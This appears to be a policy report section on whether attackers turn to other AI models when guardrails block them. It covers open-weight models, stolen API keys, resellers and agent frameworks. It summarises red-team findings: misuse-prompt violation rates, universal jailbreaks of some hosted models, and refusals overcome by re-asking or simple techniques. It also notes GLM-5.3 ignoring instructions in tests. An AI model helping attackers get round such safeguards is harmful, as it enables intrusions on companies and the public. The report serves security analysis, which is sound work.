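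## Whether blocked attackers turn to other models

A refusal or a ban stops an attacker from using one model, but the attacker may finish the work with another. Switching defeats the guardrail only if the attacker can get access to a second model that is capable enough for the task and less restrictive than the first.

Suppose a guardrail blocks 100 attackers, each of whom would have had a 60% chance of breaking into a target with the blocked model. Without the guardrail, about 60 would succeed. If 20 give up and 80 switch to another model, the number of break-ins the guardrail prevents depends on how good that other model is.

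| Substitute's chance of success | Break-ins by the 80 who switch | Break-ins prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 |
| 10% | 8 | 52 |
| 40% | 32 | 28 |
| 60% | 48 | 12 |

In the last row, the substitute is as good as the blocked model, so the guardrail prevents 12 break-ins only because some attackers give up.

Turning a newly found flaw into a working attack may take one of the best models available, but translating and ranking stolen files doesn't. The Mexican attacker used GPT-4.1 to analyse data from hundreds of servers when OpenAI already sold more capable models. Guardrails are therefore easiest to avoid for the work most like an intelligence analyst's, because an intruder who can't get a hosted model to sort stolen documents loses little by downloading one without that restriction.

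### Open-weight models

An attacker who can't buy the hardware that the largest open-weight models need can rent it, or pay a company that hosts them.

These models are also less restrictive. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts to test for cyber misuse. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it gave offensive cyber content specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

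Scale does this kind of testing for paying clients. Each prompt was a single message, so the test leaves out users who persist after a refusal. The judge read the answers but didn't establish whether their code worked. The 44% figure understates what an attacker could get from an open model, because the attacker can retrain it to stop refusing.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task during testing. The testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

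#### The assessment of Kimi K3

A model that is willing to help is of little use to an attacker if it isn't capable enough. Kimi K3's safeguards let it attempt attacks, but a joint assessment by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed it well below the best closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On the simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to get through, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, reached step 11.

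The two institutes call these results preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is less certain than their estimates for other models because it rests on one benchmark, whose 41 tasks all concern a single component of the Chrome browser. The closed models ran with their safeguards off, so the gap between them and Kimi K3 looks larger than it would be for an ordinary customer, whose requests the closed models might refuse. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a way through.

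Kimi K3 succeeded completely in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That is roughly the same as the chance of success in a single attempt with one of the strongest closed models, which succeeded six or seven times in ten.

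An attacker can therefore make up for an unreliable substitute by trying repeatedly, if attempts are cheap. In AISI's July study, a full attempt on the same network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. But the simulation had no penalty for setting off alarms, and on a monitored network each failed attempt would give the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

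#### How far open models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding the earlier closed model that an open one matches. AISI did this for two open-weight models, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) did it for one of the same two. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, using an index of cyber ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The latest estimate comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December.

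| Open-weight model | Source | Closed model or frontier it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months |

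Most estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind frontier models. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap probably narrowed in the first half of 2026 and then stayed about the same, and AISI concluded in December that it had "broadly held". Even with a steady gap, the models anyone can download keep getting more dangerous.

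Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest example of a substitute that meets all the conditions. Moonshot AI released it in October and published the weights in November. It performed comparably to Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that it refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. An attacker who could not get access to Mythos 5 could now download a model of similar ability. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and closed models have improved since June.

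AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities. Either the reduction was small, or it affected skills that AISI's networks don't test, or the model would have done even better without it.

### Other hosted models

An attacker can also switch from one company's hosted model to another's, which requires no hardware. This could be worthwhile because some closed models in Scale's results produced violations on fewer than 1% of prompts and others on considerably more. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that cost a few hundred dollars to find, but found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

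Unlike a switch to a downloaded model, a switch to another company's hosted model preserves some of the benefit of guardrails. The second company can still monitor its customers, ban them and warn others. The attacker also leaves records with each company.

It is hard to tell how often attackers switch models because of a refusal. When a company bans someone, it sees the activity stop on its own service but usually can't see whether the person gave up or opened an account elsewhere. The Mexican attacker used two companies' models, but seems mainly to have divided the work between them by task. The case shows that using several services is practical, but it is weaker evidence of how people respond to a refusal.

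### Stolen keys and illegal resellers

Some attackers get round a ban by using someone else's account. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, collected companies' AI API keys during several intrusions. A company whose key is stolen could end up paying for attacks on others. While using one of these keys for about three weeks, the suspected affiliates broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit. One of them also kept working on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

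The same criminals had good tools for finding more keys. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code.

Banning an account works if it belongs to the attacker, but if the attacker is using a stolen key, the ban cuts off a legitimate customer while the thief moves to another key. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help either, because the real owner would pass. A thief can also mix malicious requests with the owner's ordinary traffic, as the French-speaking activist did.

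Illegal resellers make this easier for people who can't steal keys themselves. The resellers that Anthropic found replaced keys as they ran out, so their customers would hardly notice a ban. The developer may see many buyers as one account, or one buyer as several. That makes it harder to connect the steps of a single operation, and connecting those steps is the main strength of account monitoring.

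But a stolen key only gets the thief past guardrails tied to an account. Refusals and classifiers still apply to each request, as they would for the owner. A key stolen from a verified security team with looser safeguards gives the thief those looser safeguards too, which is why Anthropic's seven-day limit on such keys matters. For other customers, if a key is suddenly used in ways that don't fit its owner, the developer can cancel it without closing the whole account.

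Demand for stolen access to AI is growing. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, a trade-press account of a September 2026 report by Google, reports that prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled on underground markets in 2026. In one intrusion, the attacker used a leaked credential to set up AI services and powerful computers in the victim's cloud account, then tried to get more. Attackers could also use stolen computing power like this to run an open-weight model without needing their own hardware.

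### Ready-made agent frameworks

The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had to build its own software to make Claude carry out an attack in stages. Anthropic writes that publicly available agent frameworks now do much of what that software did. This makes it easier to switch models. If a framework works with several models, an attacker who loses access to one can connect another and keep the tools, the memory and the sequence of tasks.

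Google's threat-intelligence reports describe a quick shift toward agents over the autumn. In September, the company wrote that the most forward-looking attackers were beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, advises defenders on highly automated intrusions in which attackers use frameworks made for penetration testing. By 16 November, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly deploying frameworks in which several agents work together.

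Both criminals and governments are interested in such tools. CyberInsider, summarising the September report, says that one criminal used such a framework to build and launch a large login-theft operation in under six hours. SecurityWeek reports that a Chinese group had been experimenting with AI development tools to automate intrusions. The operator of the retail campaign, who spent about $25 per attempt, also relied on open-source frameworks.

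These reports are good evidence of a trend but don't show how large it is, because they describe individual cases and don't count attacks with and without frameworks. Google also sells security services, and it learns of many intrusions through clients of Mandiant, its incident-response business. The spread of frameworks doesn't prove that guardrails drove attackers to them, since automating an attack saves time even if no model has refused to help.

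### What attackers lose by switching

Some attackers still seem to value closed models. The price of stolen accounts is rising, and the group GTG-50020 failed in its attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model. Attackers would have less reason to steal access to paid models if free ones were just as good.

Price is an imperfect guide, though, because an attacker might want a stolen account even if an open-weight model could do the job. A stolen account needs no hardware, is billed to someone else and hides the user's identity.

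Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the strongest closed models kept a clear advantage in the hardest, longest operations. Irregular attributes this less to basic knowledge of cybersecurity than to reliability and efficiency, meaning how well a model keeps a long operation coherent and adapts when something goes wrong. An attacker who switches to a weaker model and has to supervise it more closely loses some of the time AI was supposed to save, and an unskilled attacker may not be able to supervise it at all.

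Irregular's later tests of GLM-5.3 support the same conclusion. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an openly available model but still behind the leading models. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which during an attack could lead it to alert the victim or destroy the data the intruder wanted to steal.

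But this disadvantage is shrinking. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios that Irregular uses. Closed models began to complete some of them early in 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer.

Tests with the safeguards off also leave out the refusals that a criminal without verified access would meet. A capable closed model that refuses may be less useful to that criminal than a weaker model that attempts the work. As guardrails on closed models improve, more attackers have a reason to use a weaker model instead.

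### Whether a lead of some months helps defenders

AISI describes the gap of four to seven months as preparation time for defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April was a good use of this time, because Project Glasswing's members found thousands of flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

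In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of the same attacks worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison because it competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI's experience with other open-weight models makes the result for GLM-5.3 plausible. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders.

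After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write and release a repair, and every user has to install it. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the first day of a four-month lead over attackers, and the maker takes two months to release a repair. A customer who installs it within a month is safe at least a month before attackers get a model that can find the same flaw. A customer who takes three months stays exposed for about a month after attackers get that model. Publishing the repair can also show attackers where the flaw was.

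Slow repair of flaws may be the larger problem. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that frontier models are finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, a longer lead would mostly add to the backlog, unless AI also speeds up repairs.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the end of a lead matters as much as the warnings suggest. In the autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level of ability and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of an existing trend.

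A wave of disclosures of critical flaws followed, and some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. In one of the essay's examples, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an openly available model, to find a serious flaw in the Firefox browser months after defenders got their head start. The flaw would let a malicious website copy files from a visitor's computer, but Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to complete several other steps before anyone came to harm.

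A month or two without a disaster is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Attackers need time to adopt a new model, and victims often discover a breach long after it happens. A rise in reported flaws is also ambiguous, because it can mean that defenders are finding them first.

Defenders also gain when the lead ends. Those without verified access get a capable model that doesn't refuse them, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* includes a reply from a critic, Papadatos, who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Delangue's argument applies best to organisations that can deploy a new defence quickly, which many of the most likely victims can't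 do.

### What common standards and export controls could change

If every major company met a common standard like FAR.AI's proposed minimum, an attacker blocked by one hosted service would gain less by switching to another. The standard would do little about open-weight models unless it covered them too. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but not open ones, so the models with the most supervision are those whose developers can already intervene.

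Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Such regulation would be difficult because, as Z.ai acknowledged when it announced GLM-5.3, a developer can't control how people change or use a model once its weights are public. A government could forbid companies to host or sell the model, which would inconvenience honest users and some criminals, but it couldn't retrieve copies already downloaded.

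Export controls have a similar gap. The US directive of June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. Such a control can make a closed model harder to reach, but it doesn't stop a foreign developer from giving away a comparable one. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone.

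Controls on computer chips might do more, because they affect how quickly a rival can train its next model and how many copies it can run. Woodward and Rogoyski note that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Slower progress in Chinese open-weight models would lengthen the lead, but it would also weaken the models that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend smaller countries keep available in case a foreign government cuts off the closed ones.

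The last chance to apply a standard to an open-weight model is before the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot has twice offered a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. The plan for Kimi K3 left up to eleven days between the hosted release and the weights, and the British and American institutes published their preliminary assessment on the seventh day. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI's results appeared in December, after the weights were public.
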